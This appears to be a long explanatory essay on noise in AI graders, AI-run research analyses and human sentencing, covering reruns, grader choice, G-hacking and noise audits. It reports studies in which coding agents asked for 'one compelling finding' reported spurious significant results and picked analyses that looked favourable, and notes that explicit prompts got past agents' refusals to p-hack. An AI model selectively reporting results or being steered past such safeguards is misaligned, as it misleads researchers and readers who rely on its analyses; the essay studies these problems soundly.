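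With 1,000 replies, each with a 4% chance of an unusual verdict, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points and the best of five runs scores only 0.7 points above average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a specialised grader's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.36 to 0.93 points over five passes, so the best of five would be about 0.4 to 1.1 points above average. A gain that small helps only a developer whose model is already near the pass mark.

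Rankings can stay stable across repeated runs for the same reason. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, Ayyagari found that the set of models in each top group stayed the same in all ten runs, although about 5% of individual verdicts changed. But with the noisier Claude Sonnet graders, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

A decision about a single item has no such protection. By the formula for repeated tries, a post that a moderation grader rejects in 90% of runs has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. A pass mark that allows no unsafe replies has the same weakness, because the verdict on one borderline reply can decide the outcome.

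### Choosing the grader

A developer can often gain more by changing the grader than by rerunning it. In *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), nine graders scored 120 items three times each. Each grader's scores were consistent across runs, but the graders hardly agreed with one another (alpha = 0.042). Their scoring patterns were so regular that a program could identify the grader from the scores alone 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

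An alpha near zero doesn't necessarily mean the graders had unrelated opinions about which items were better. Some graders were harsher than others, and a constant difference in harshness can lower alpha even when two graders rank everything in the same order. But with a fixed pass mark, harshness can decide whether an item passes. A developer who finds that one grader usually scores 5 points higher needs only a single run with that grader.

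Graders also interpret the same criterion differently. In Lau's study, one user asked the company's chatbot for a diagram, and it explained why it couldn't provide one. Gemini gave the reply full marks for completeness because the reply justified the refusal, while GPT-4o gave it half marks because the reply suggested no alternatives. Neither score is clearly wrong, but if the company required at least 0.8 before sending a reply, this one would have been sent with Gemini as the grader and blocked with GPT-4o.

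The six graders that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested also sorted the users' questions into safe, unsafe, or open to both good and bad uses. Gemma labeled 13% of the questions about regulated advice and automated decisions safe, while Llama labeled 81% safe. The graders' rates were much closer on questions about violence and other obvious harms, where each labeled less than 10% safe. Switching graders therefore changes the results most where people are most likely to disagree about what safety requires.

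Ayyagari compared how rerunning one grader and switching graders affected leaderboards. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every grader that judged them. MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the grader. Yagubyan's two graders, both from OpenAI, preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 tasks. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, so a developer who has to keep the same grader may still be able to change its verdict by changing the prompt.

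Repeating the test would not expose this kind of selection. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how well graders agreed with themselves at temperature 0. Across 16 graders, the average was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect, and 0.911 on a harder set of questions. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, yet it picked the answer in one position in 69% of comparisons, even though it saw every pair in both orders. Someone who knew of this preference could put their preferred model's answers in that position and get nearly the same result every time. A developer who tried nine graders and reported only the most lenient could also truthfully say that that grader's verdicts barely change on a rerun.

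## Researchers who rerun an AI analysis and report one result

Researchers can run an AI analysis more than once and report only the result they prefer. Suppose an economist gives a model employment records from before and after a rise in the minimum wage and asks whether the rise reduced employment. The model finds no clear effect. The economist sends the same files and question in a new session and gets an analysis that shows heavy job losses. The economist then publishes the second analysis, with its code and tables, and doesn't mention the first.

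Coding agents, AI models that can open files and write and run programs, make it easy to rerun an analysis and report one result because they produce a whole analysis from one request. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 surveyed social scientists had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents.

### From trying prompts to "G-hacking"

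In a 2023 paper, the economist John Horton proposed using AI models in place of people in economic experiments, and warned that researchers might try one prompt after another until they liked the answer. The latest version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2026), includes an example that shows which kind of retry can help a researcher get a preferred answer. Horton, Filippas and Manning told GPT-4 that a shop had raised the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm and asked whether this was fair. They varied the size of the increase and the political views they assigned to the model, and asked 100 times for each combination.

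In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, so asking again would rarely have produced a different one. Changing the politics assigned to the model would have, because it called the increases unfair when given socialist views and was more accepting of them when given libertarian views. Horton and his co-authors also translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variants designed to produce different answers, and they reported all the prompts they tried.

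Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, coined "G-hacking" for running a generative model several times on the same task and keeping only the results that support a hypothesis. They modelled the term on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one has a p-value low enough to count as statistically significant, which in many fields means below 0.05. Wang and Wang note that a model's randomness gives a G-hacker "plausible deniability".

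### Fifty runs on finance texts

To find out how much G-hacking is possible, Wang and Wang gave three OpenAI models five kinds of task common in finance and accounting research. They ran each task 50 times over 50 days, using a new random seed each time, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs.

On the simplest tasks, reruns gave researchers few different results to choose from. When two of the models judged whether a sentence from a company report was about the future, each gave the same label in all 50 runs for more than 92% of sentences. Judgments of whether a text was positive or negative were about as consistent. The models were less consistent when they sorted statements from the US central bank into five classes, from favouring low interest rates to favouring high ones (kappa between 0.86 and 0.91). The weaker models' forecasts of company earnings varied substantially between runs,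 and Wang and Wang concede that G-hacking remains possible with such forecasts.

Wang and Wang also simulated how the variation affects a study's conclusions. Their simulated study used a regression to test whether the length of a model's summaries is related to some outcome. They treated one set of summary lengths as the truth and repeated the regression with 1,000 other sets drawn from the 50 runs. The conclusions about significance were correct 97.35% of the time, and 98.49% of the time when they averaged each length over three runs.

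This simulation doesn't quite test G-hacking, because it scores sets drawn at random and a G-hacker would pick the best one. But false findings of significance made up 1.28% of all conclusions, so a researcher who tried five sets could obtain one in at most 6.4% of cases. The risk is low because the regression uses about a thousand summaries, and random errors in their lengths largely cancel out. A long safety test is hard to pass by rerunning the grader for the same reason.

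Combining runs reduces the risk further. Wang and Wang tested this on central bank sentences that a model had labeled inconsistently across runs. They gave each sentence the majority label from five runs, and repeated this 50 times. With GPT-4o-mini, all 50 majority labels matched for about 55% of these sentences, up from none with single runs. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five runs.

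More consistent labels were not always more accurate, because a majority vote makes errors more likely on sentences that a model usually gets wrong. In a separate test on financial news, combining runs raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy score on sentences where its runs disagreed from about 0.75 to 0.84, but lowered GPT-3.5's from about 0.28 to below 0.23.

### Other models and other prompts

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also studied models that label texts for researchers in *Large Language Model Hacking*, and reached a much more alarming conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying a writer's political position, with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels.

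For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. A researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. These rates assume the researcher tries many combinations and reports the one that best suits their aim. But an honest researcher who picked one reasonable combination would still reach a wrong conclusion on about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half of them with small ones.

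The two studies' results are compatible because Wang and Wang reran the same model with the same prompt, while Baumann and colleagues changed both. One model can label a text the same way 50 times while another consistently labels it differently, as the AI graders did. There is some sign of this in Wang and Wang's data, where the models differed notably in how often they called texts positive or negative.

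The two studies do conflict over what a researcher should conclude. Wang and Wang infer that the risk of G-hacking is low for most work in finance and accounting. That follows if G-hacking means repeating one prompt to one model, but a researcher who wants a particular result can also change the prompt or the model. They advise researchers to disclose the number of runs, but this would not reveal such changes unless researchers also disclosed every model and prompt they used.

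### Agents that choose the analysis

Coding agents give researchers more room to select a result than models that only label texts, because the agents also decide what to measure and which statistical method to use. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked each to test six hypotheses, with no hint about the desired answer. For the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year.

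Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in number of shares, and this choice explained 95% of that disagreement. Among agents that made the same choice, the span was at most 0.25 points. On another hypothesis, about market efficiency, two ways of computing the same statistic gave typical estimates with opposite signs. All of these choices have precedents in published research, so a researcher could defend whichever one gave the preferred answer.

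Reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it greatly, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. Gao and Xiao also found that Opus and Sonnet, two sizes of Claude model, had stable preferences for particular measures. Switching between the two models would therefore change the answer more reliably than rerunning either one.

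Researchers had AI agents list and test the defensible alternatives to the analyses in ten published management studies. Depending on the paper, the main finding kept its direction and stayed significant in 0% to 78% of the alternatives. An AI agent decided which alternatives were valid and rejected the published main choice of analysis in three papers, so the low survival rates partly reflect its standards. Still, most of these findings could have disappeared if a different competent analyst, human or AI, had done the work.

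Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their subtitle describes the agents as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable", which suggests that the agents' estimates varied less than the conclusions they drew from them.

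Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put the same question to agents with assigned beliefs, using data from the same survey. Some agents were told that they believed immigration strengthens support for the welfare state, and others that they believed it weakens that support. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one model to report.

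The agents' estimates followed their assigned beliefs. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. Similar gaps appeared on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

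Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they tried more models, and grew again when they picked one to report. An agent that stops after a few models has fewer chances to move towards the answer its user wants.

Reading the reports wouldn't have exposed the selection. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts worked from summaries, not the code, and often disagreed with one another, so they may have missed some errors. But reports on both sides passed at similar rates, and a review of one report can't reveal the 99 models that the agent fitted and left out.

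### Agents under instructions to find something

Some researchers may ask an AI outright for a significant result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But according to Miao and colleagues, two studies of AI analysts found that suitably explicit prompts could get past the safeguards and inflate the estimates, while hinting at a preferred direction had modest effects.

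An innocent-sounding request can be enough to make newer AI agents report a false positive. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%.

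A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time on such data. A researcher would have to pick the best of about 15 independent tests to reach 54%, and the best of about 41 to reach 88%. An agent can carry out this search in one session, so a researcher who asked only once and discarded nothing may still be publishing the best of many tries.

This result is consistent with the refusals because the requests were different. Asher and colleagues asked for something the agents recognised as misconduct, whereas it is normal to tell a research assistant to find something compelling. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues show that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

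The agents' behaviour also varied between tasks. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

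### What a favourable verdict is worth after hidden tries

Bayes' rule shows how much hidden tries weaken the evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model gives a favourable verdict with probability 0.8 if a claim deserves one and 0.2 if it doesn't. One favourable verdict then multiplies the odds that the claim deserves it by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

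If the researcher can try up to k times and show only a favourable verdict, the reader learns just that at least one try succeeded. The odds are multiplied by

(1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.8^k)

| Hidden tries allowed | Favourable verdict if deserving | Favourable verdict if undeserving | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 |
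| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 |

Extra tries add little to a deserving claim's chance of success, but five tries raise an undeserving claim's chance from 20% to 67%. A reader who started at even odds should be 80% confident in a claim that succeeded on its only try, but only 60% confident if the result was the best of five. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, five tries would cost $8.40.

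Disclosing every try restores the information lost by reporting only one result. Each favourable verdict multiplies the odds by 4 and each unfavourable one divides them by 4, so an unfavourable verdict followed by a favourable one leaves the odds unchanged. If the first favourable verdict comes on the third try, after two unfavourable ones, the full record counts against the claim, even though the favourable reply reads the same as it would have on the first try.

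Hidden tries also hurt researchers who ask only once. Suppose readers think that half of all researchers allow themselves five tries and the other half just one. A favourable verdict from an unknown researcher then multiplies the odds by about 2.1, because readers can't tell which half the researcher belongs to. A researcher who asked only once therefore loses nearly half of the factor of 4, unless they can prove it was their only run.

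The calculation assumes that the tries are independent once we know whether the claim is deserving. At the other extreme, the model might always give the same verdict on a given claim, favouring 80% of deserving claims and 20% of undeserving ones. Asking five times would then add no information, so a favourable verdict would still multiply the odds that the claim is deserving by 4. Five favourable verdicts would also multiply the odds by only 4, whereas five independent ones would multiply them by 1,024.

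The labels in Wang and Wang's simplest tasks are close to this extreme, so hidden repeats do little damage there. Changing the model or prompt can make the repeats more independent and therefore more damaging. The true factor for a best-of-five verdict is usually between 1.5 and 4, but it can be lower if the researcher looks for a model or prompt that favours the claim regardless of its merit.

The same reasoning applies to the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding. GPT-6.1-Sol reported significance 88% of the time when there was no real effect. Even if it always reported significance when there was one, its report would multiply the odds of a real effect by only 1/0.88, or 1.14. For Claude Opus 5.5, the maximum is 1.85. A reader who also knows the exact p-value may learn more, but under that prompt, either agent's report of significance is weak evidence on its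 own.

### Why the discarded runs leave no trail

Economists searched for favourable results long before they had coding agents, but the search used to take longer and leave more evidence. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls the AI version "invisible forking" and gives three reasons why it is worse. A new analysis takes seconds instead of hours. The assistant has no record of earlier attempts, so it can't flag that the present one is the fifth. And in a conversation, each new attempt feels like a refinement of the last, when it is another draw from the possible results.

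Ashton's second reason applies to separate sessions, because a single conversation keeps the earlier attempts in its transcript. In a new session with memory switched off, the model writes up the fifth analysis as if it were the first. Memory features wouldn't help the article's readers much, because the notes stay in the researcher's account.

An analyst who writes code by hand tends to accumulate scripts and output files, and has to delete them to hide the search. Ashton argues that an analyst using an AI assistant has to make an effort to create a record. Publishing the code for the chosen analysis doesn't provide that record. Other researchers can run the code and get exactly the published result, which confirms that the calculation is correct but doesn't show whether the analyst tried others.

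Disclosure rules have not worked well so far. He and Bu's study of 5.2 million papers, cited by Ashton, found that 70% of journals had adopted policies on AI use but only 0.1% of papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed using AI. Researchers who don't mention using a model are unlikely to report how many times they ran it. Registering questions in advance and logging every run, as *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) does with its agents' searches, would give readers more to check.

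Gunsilius and colleagues have found a way to detect some selection without a log. They reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsamples of the data, recording how often it chooses the same analysis. They divide how often it does so on subsamples where that analysis looks favourable by how often it does so overall. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis when it looks favourable as it is overall, they double the reported p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In their simulations, this reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

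The method works only for choices the agent made. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher fixed the prompt before seeing any results, and exclude changes a person makes afterwards. If the economist discards four sessions and submits the fifth, replaying the agent can show whether the agent favoured significant results within that session, but can't reveal the other four.

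## Human judges and models sentencing the same offender

Human judges also reach different verdicts on identical facts. In an exam for future judges in Poland, 232 candidates sentenced the same offender from the same court file, and their sentences ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. A model that varies only a little from run to run seems better by comparison, but it isn't necessarily harder to exploit, because a user can ask it a hundred times and keep the mildest sentence, which no defendant can do with judges.

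### One court file and 232 sentences

Poland had held the exam for decades before Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed that it could also serve as an experiment. He and Justin Pickett of the University at Albany analysed the candidates' sentences in *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), first published online in December 2025. Each candidate had 390 minutes to study a file of more than 100 pages, write a judgment and justify the sentence at length.

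According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% of the candidates imposed a suspended prison sentence, which an offender serves only after breaking its conditions. Another 30% chose community service, 9% chose prison and 5% chose a fine. Two candidates picked at random would choose different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Those who chose the same kind often disagreed on the amount. Fines varied by orders of magnitude, and prison terms ran from a few months to several years. For one theft, the punishments included a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, four months in prison and 300 hours of community service.

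Researchers who study such disagreement usually compare sentences in real cases or survey judges about imaginary ones. No two real cases are identical, so a difference in sentence may reflect a detail the researchers didn't record. In a survey, a judge may spend five minutes on a few lines about an invented crime. Uhl calls the answers "cheap talk" because a careless one has no consequences for the judge or any defendant. Judges may also fill gaps in the description with different guesses. The researcher would then mistake carelessness and guesses for disagreement about punishment.

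The exam candidates had a full file, most of a working day and a strong reason to take care, since their careers depended on the result. They were also all early in their careers, so differences in experience can't explain much of the spread.

But they were candidates, and sitting judges may behave differently. Judges who work in a court for years may pick up its usual sentences, which would make their decisions more alike. They also differ more in age and experience than candidates do, which could make their sentences vary more. The candidates were writing for an examiner, and some may have chosen the sentence that was easiest to defend instead of the one they would impose in court. A simpler case might also have divided the candidates less.

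### Splitting noise into parts

Each candidate sentenced the offender only once, so the exam can't show whether a candidate who gave a harsh sentence is harsh in general, particularly dislikes thieves, or was having a bad day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate these possibilities in their book *Noise* (2021).

They start from an equation that, as Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, is trivial but extremely important:

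mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Noise then divides into three parts, which also add up as squares:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the difference between judges in average severity. Pattern noise is how much harsher or milder a judge is on a particular case than that judge's average severity would predict. Research described by BI Norwegian Business School (2026) found that the generally stricter judge is often not the stricter one in a particular case. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

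Suppose two judges each sentence a thief and a burglar twice, without remembering the first time. Suppose also that the right sentences are 12 months for the thief and 24 for the burglar.

| | Thief (right sentence 12 months) | Burglar (right sentence 24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 18 and 20 | 26 and 28 |
| Lenient judge | 8 and 10 | 24 and 26 |

The eight sentences are 2 months too long on average, so the bias is 2. The strict judge's average error is +5 and the lenient judge's is −1. Each is 3 months from the overall average, so level noise is 3. The strict judge's average error is +7 on the thief and +3 on the burglar, each 2 months from that judge's usual +5. The lenient judge's errors differ from his or her usual −1 by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so pattern noise is 2. Each judge's two sentences for the same offender are 1 month above and below their average,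 so occasion noise is 1. The mean squared error is 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 18, and squaring and averaging the eight errors directly gives the same number.

Nobody knows the right sentence for a real burglar. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's warning that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error presupposes a true value. But in the example, only the bias depends on the right sentences. Anyone could calculate the three parts of noise from the table without those sentences, the 12 and the 24. An organisation can therefore run what the book calls a noise audit, giving the same realistic case to people who do the same job and measuring how far apart their answers are. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' answers to differ by about 10%, but the difference was 55%.

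### The same parts in models

If two models replace the two judges, level noise comes from the choice of model, because some AI graders are harsher than others on nearly everything. Pattern noise comes from models that differ only on certain cases. For example, the six safety graders that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested nearly agreed on questions about violence but differed widely on those about regulated advice. Occasion noise is the variation between repeated runs of one model on the same text.

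Occasion noise is hard to measure in people, because someone who recognises a case tends to repeat the earlier answer. It's the easiest part of the noise to measure in a model when each session is fresh, which may be why so many studies report it. A study that only repeats questions doesn't measure the other two parts, which account for 13 of the 14 units of squared noise in the example.

An institution could remove level noise by giving every case to one model, but that model's severity would then bias every sentence. In the example, the mean squared error would rise from 18 to 30 if the strict judge decided all the cases, and fall to 6 if the lenient judge did. Either way, there would be no disagreement between judges to show whether the error had risen or fallen.

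In *LLMS on TRIAL*, Hu et al. (2026) tested models on judicial decisions and found that more inconsistency was associated with less bias. Part of this association could be an artefact, since random variation makes bias harder to detect, but it's a reason not to assume that the most consistent model is the fairest.

### Asylum judges and sentencing guidelines

Judges can differ greatly in severity. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges on asylum, the protection a country gives to people who face persecution at home. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Those two judges were the extremes, but half of the Miami judges deviated from the court's average grant rate for Colombians by more than 50%. Clerks assign the cases at random,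 so judges who hear many applicants from one country should get a broadly similar mix.

Nearly two decades later, the extremes were even further apart. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from the nonpartisan data research project TRAC, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ran from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. This comparison is rougher than the one for Colombians in Miami because it includes applicants from all countries. Judges' caseloads can also differ in how many applicants have lawyers or are in detention.

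Asylum decisions have since become much more uniform, with judges now denying most claims. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026, down from more than half during part of Joe Biden's presidency. The Trump administration had replaced many judges, but those who stayed changed too. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters now denied a larger share, by an average of 33 percentage points. Occasion noise would have moved some judges' denial rates up and others down, so it doesn't explain a shift by so many judges in one direction.

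Two judges who each granted half of all claims at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each granted 5.5% at random would agree 90% of the time. Noise between immigration judges has therefore probably fallen, but that doesn't help an applicant with a strong claim. If the right grant rate is well above 5.5%, the courts are now less noisy but biased against applicants.

The United States tried to reduce noise in criminal sentencing with federal guidelines, which go back to a 1984 law. Before the guidelines, one defendant could get months and another several years for the same crime. The guidelines, which raised Joseph Deleon's penalty for the convenience store robbery, bound judges until 2005 and have been advisory since. Kahneman told Nesterak that once they became advisory, noise "came back roughly to the previous level" and judges were happier. He gave no figures for the fall or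 the rebound, so his account is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

Judges had resisted the guidelines because they regarded their own sense of justice as the proper way to measure a crime. Poland also tried legislation, but *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* (Mamak et al., 2022) found that the reform changed which punishments courts used without radically reducing the disparities between courts. For asylum cases, *Refugee Roulette* recommends better training and stronger appeals, but not quotas. In his response to it, summarised in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky also cautioned against drastic remedies.

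### Models beside 123 retired judges

Models might achieve the uniform sentencing that rules for judges did not. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one involving rape and the other violence. The researchers tried several kinds of prompt, including some with worked examples and some asking for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model also deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The researchers infer from this that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

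They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and call the judges' average a conservative benchmark. In their view, a model that does better even by this minimal standard is closer to any plausible correct answer. That is true if the model's average equals the judges' average, because the model then has the same bias as the judges and less noise, but it can be false if the averages differ.

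Suppose the judges' sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 24, and a model imposes 80 months every time. The model passes the test because it is always 20 months from the judges' average, which is less than their standard deviation. But if the right sentence is 40 months, the model is wrong by 40 months in every case, while the judges' root mean squared error is √(20² + 24²), or about 31 months. The judges' error is smaller than the model's for any right sentence below about 56 months. A model that always gives the same sentence passes if that sentence is within one standard deviation of the judges' average.

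Averaging 123 sentences gives a precise estimate of what judges tend to do, but it can't remove an error that they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent evaluators a group of k is worth when their biases have a correlation of ρ:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between judges' biases were ρ = 0.5, averaging the 123 judges' sentences would cancel out those biases only about as well as averaging the sentences of two independent judges. Judges trained in the same legal system probably share many biases. Models learn from legal texts that judges wrote, so a model may come close to the judges' average by picking up their shared biases.

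Averaging also makes sense only for sentences on a single scale. The Polish candidates split mainly between suspended prison terms and community service, and no punishment lies halfway between those. Even on one scale, if half the judges favour 12 months and half favour 60, the average is 36 months, which none of them would impose.

The finding that models vary less is better supported than the claim about accuracy, but it depends on which kinds of variation are compared. The spread among the 123 judges includes level, pattern and occasion noise, while repeated runs of one model contain only occasion noise. A fair comparison would therefore measure the spread among different judges against the spread among different models. The retired judges were also deciding invented cases with no career at stake, so some of their spread may come from the inattention that worried Uhl.

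Whether AI graders appear more consistent than people depends on whether each grader is compared with itself or with another grader. Each of the two graders agreed with itself 86% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Yagubyan compares these figures with an earlier finding that people agreed with each other 81% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The comparison is rough because the people and the graders judged different material.

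The fair comparison favours models for missing contract terms, where Arbel and Hoffman report much more disagreement among people than among different models. This result may not carry over to sentencing, because contracts often contain clues to a missing term, but a court file doesn't specify the correct sentence length.

### Precedent and sympathy

Some of the variation among human judges may come from considerations that don't affect models' decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly, while the judges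 had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Only about eight judges decided each version, so the evidence about them is limited.

Posner and Saran then used prompts to try to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but failed. *Judge AI: A Case-Study of Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) gives the wording of two such prompts. In one, they told the model to take the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic qualities into account because real judges often do. In the other, they asked it to predict how many of 25 appeal judges would uphold the decision.

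The effect of sympathy on judges is hard to classify as either noise or bias. It creates pattern noise only if some judges respond more than others. If it moved every judge equally, it wouldn't make them disagree, and whether they were biased would depend on whether sympathy ought to count, which is itself contested.

In the car accident case, where GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual errors. Posner said this in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He suggested that the models' consistency may be a weakness, since students apply rules just as rigidly and few people would want students as judges. When a case is close enough to go either way, he said, he wants a human to make the arbitrary choice so that people can argue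 about it.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed far less noise than laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed legal rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and largely ignored the rules when told to decide by justice. Giving the models precedents or requiring them to explain their decisions made little difference.

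### One judge or a hundred sessions

A defendant before a randomly assigned judge gets one draw from a wide range of possible sentences. In the Polish exam, about one candidate in twenty imposed a fine. If a model imposes a fine in only 1% of sessions, it is more consistent on this point than the candidates were, but a defence lawyer who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply recommending a fine.

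The same thing happens with the length of a sentence. Arbuzov points out that the highest of several equally unbiased estimates is the one with the largest upward error. Likewise, a lawyer who picks the mildest of many sentences picks the one with the largest downward error. If the sentences follow a bell curve, the formula for the best of several grader runs gives an expected value for the mildest of 10 about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, and for the mildest of 100 about 2.51 below.

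| Standard deviation | Mildest of 1 | Mildest of 10 | Mildest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0 | 15.4 months below average | 25.1 months below average |
| 4 months | 0 | 6.2 months below average | 10.0 months below average |
| 1 month | 0 | 1.5 months below average | 2.5 months below average |

If judges' sentences for the same offender are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 months, only about 16% of defendants would get a sentence at least 10 months below the average. A model with a standard deviation of 4 months has less than a sixth of the judges' variance, but someone who asks it 100 times can expect the lowest sentence to be about 10 months below its average. They could then show that sentence in court, though it wouldn't be binding as a judge's is.

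Reducing a model's noise makes asking again less effective. If the standard deviation fell from 4 months to 2, someone who used to need 10 tries would need nearly 600 for the same average gain. Asking again is useless only if the verdict never changes, which may be true of GPT-5 on the accident case.

Even then, a user can exploit level and pattern noise by choosing the model. If the two judges in the earlier example were models without occasion noise, the strict one would always give the thief 19 months and the lenient one 9, so the thief's lawyer would need just one session with the lenient model. The burglar's lawyer would gain only 2 months from the same choice, and might look for a third model that is milder on burglary.

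A party could also choose its instructions to suit its case. With the models Katz and Zamir tested, a party favored by the rules could tell the model to follow the law, and an opponent with the more sympathetic story could tell it to do justice.

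## Court rules on deciding alike and on asking again

People looked for favourable judges long before AI models existed, and courts have developed rules that make favourable judges harder to seek out. Some rules get different judges to decide like cases alike, so the outcome depends less on which judge a party draws. Others stop a party who has lost from bringing the same dispute again. Neither kind can replace the other, because a losing party could keep bringing the same dispute even if judges always agreed, and a court that heard each dispute only once could still decide two identical disputes in opposite ways.

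### Precedents that the judges think are wrong

Joseph Deleon, who robbed a cashier at gunpoint, lost his appeal in 2024 even though all three judges preferred his reading of the sentencing guidelines. They had to follow *United States v. Jones* (1994), in which their court had held that robbers physically restrain people by leaving them "no alternative but compliance". In 2013 the court had applied this test to a man who only pretended to have a gun. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote the opinion upholding Deleon's sentence and a separate one, joined by Judge Nancy Abudu, arguing that the earlier decisions don't fit the guidelines' text. Judge Newsom agreed in the opinion that contains his chatbot queries.

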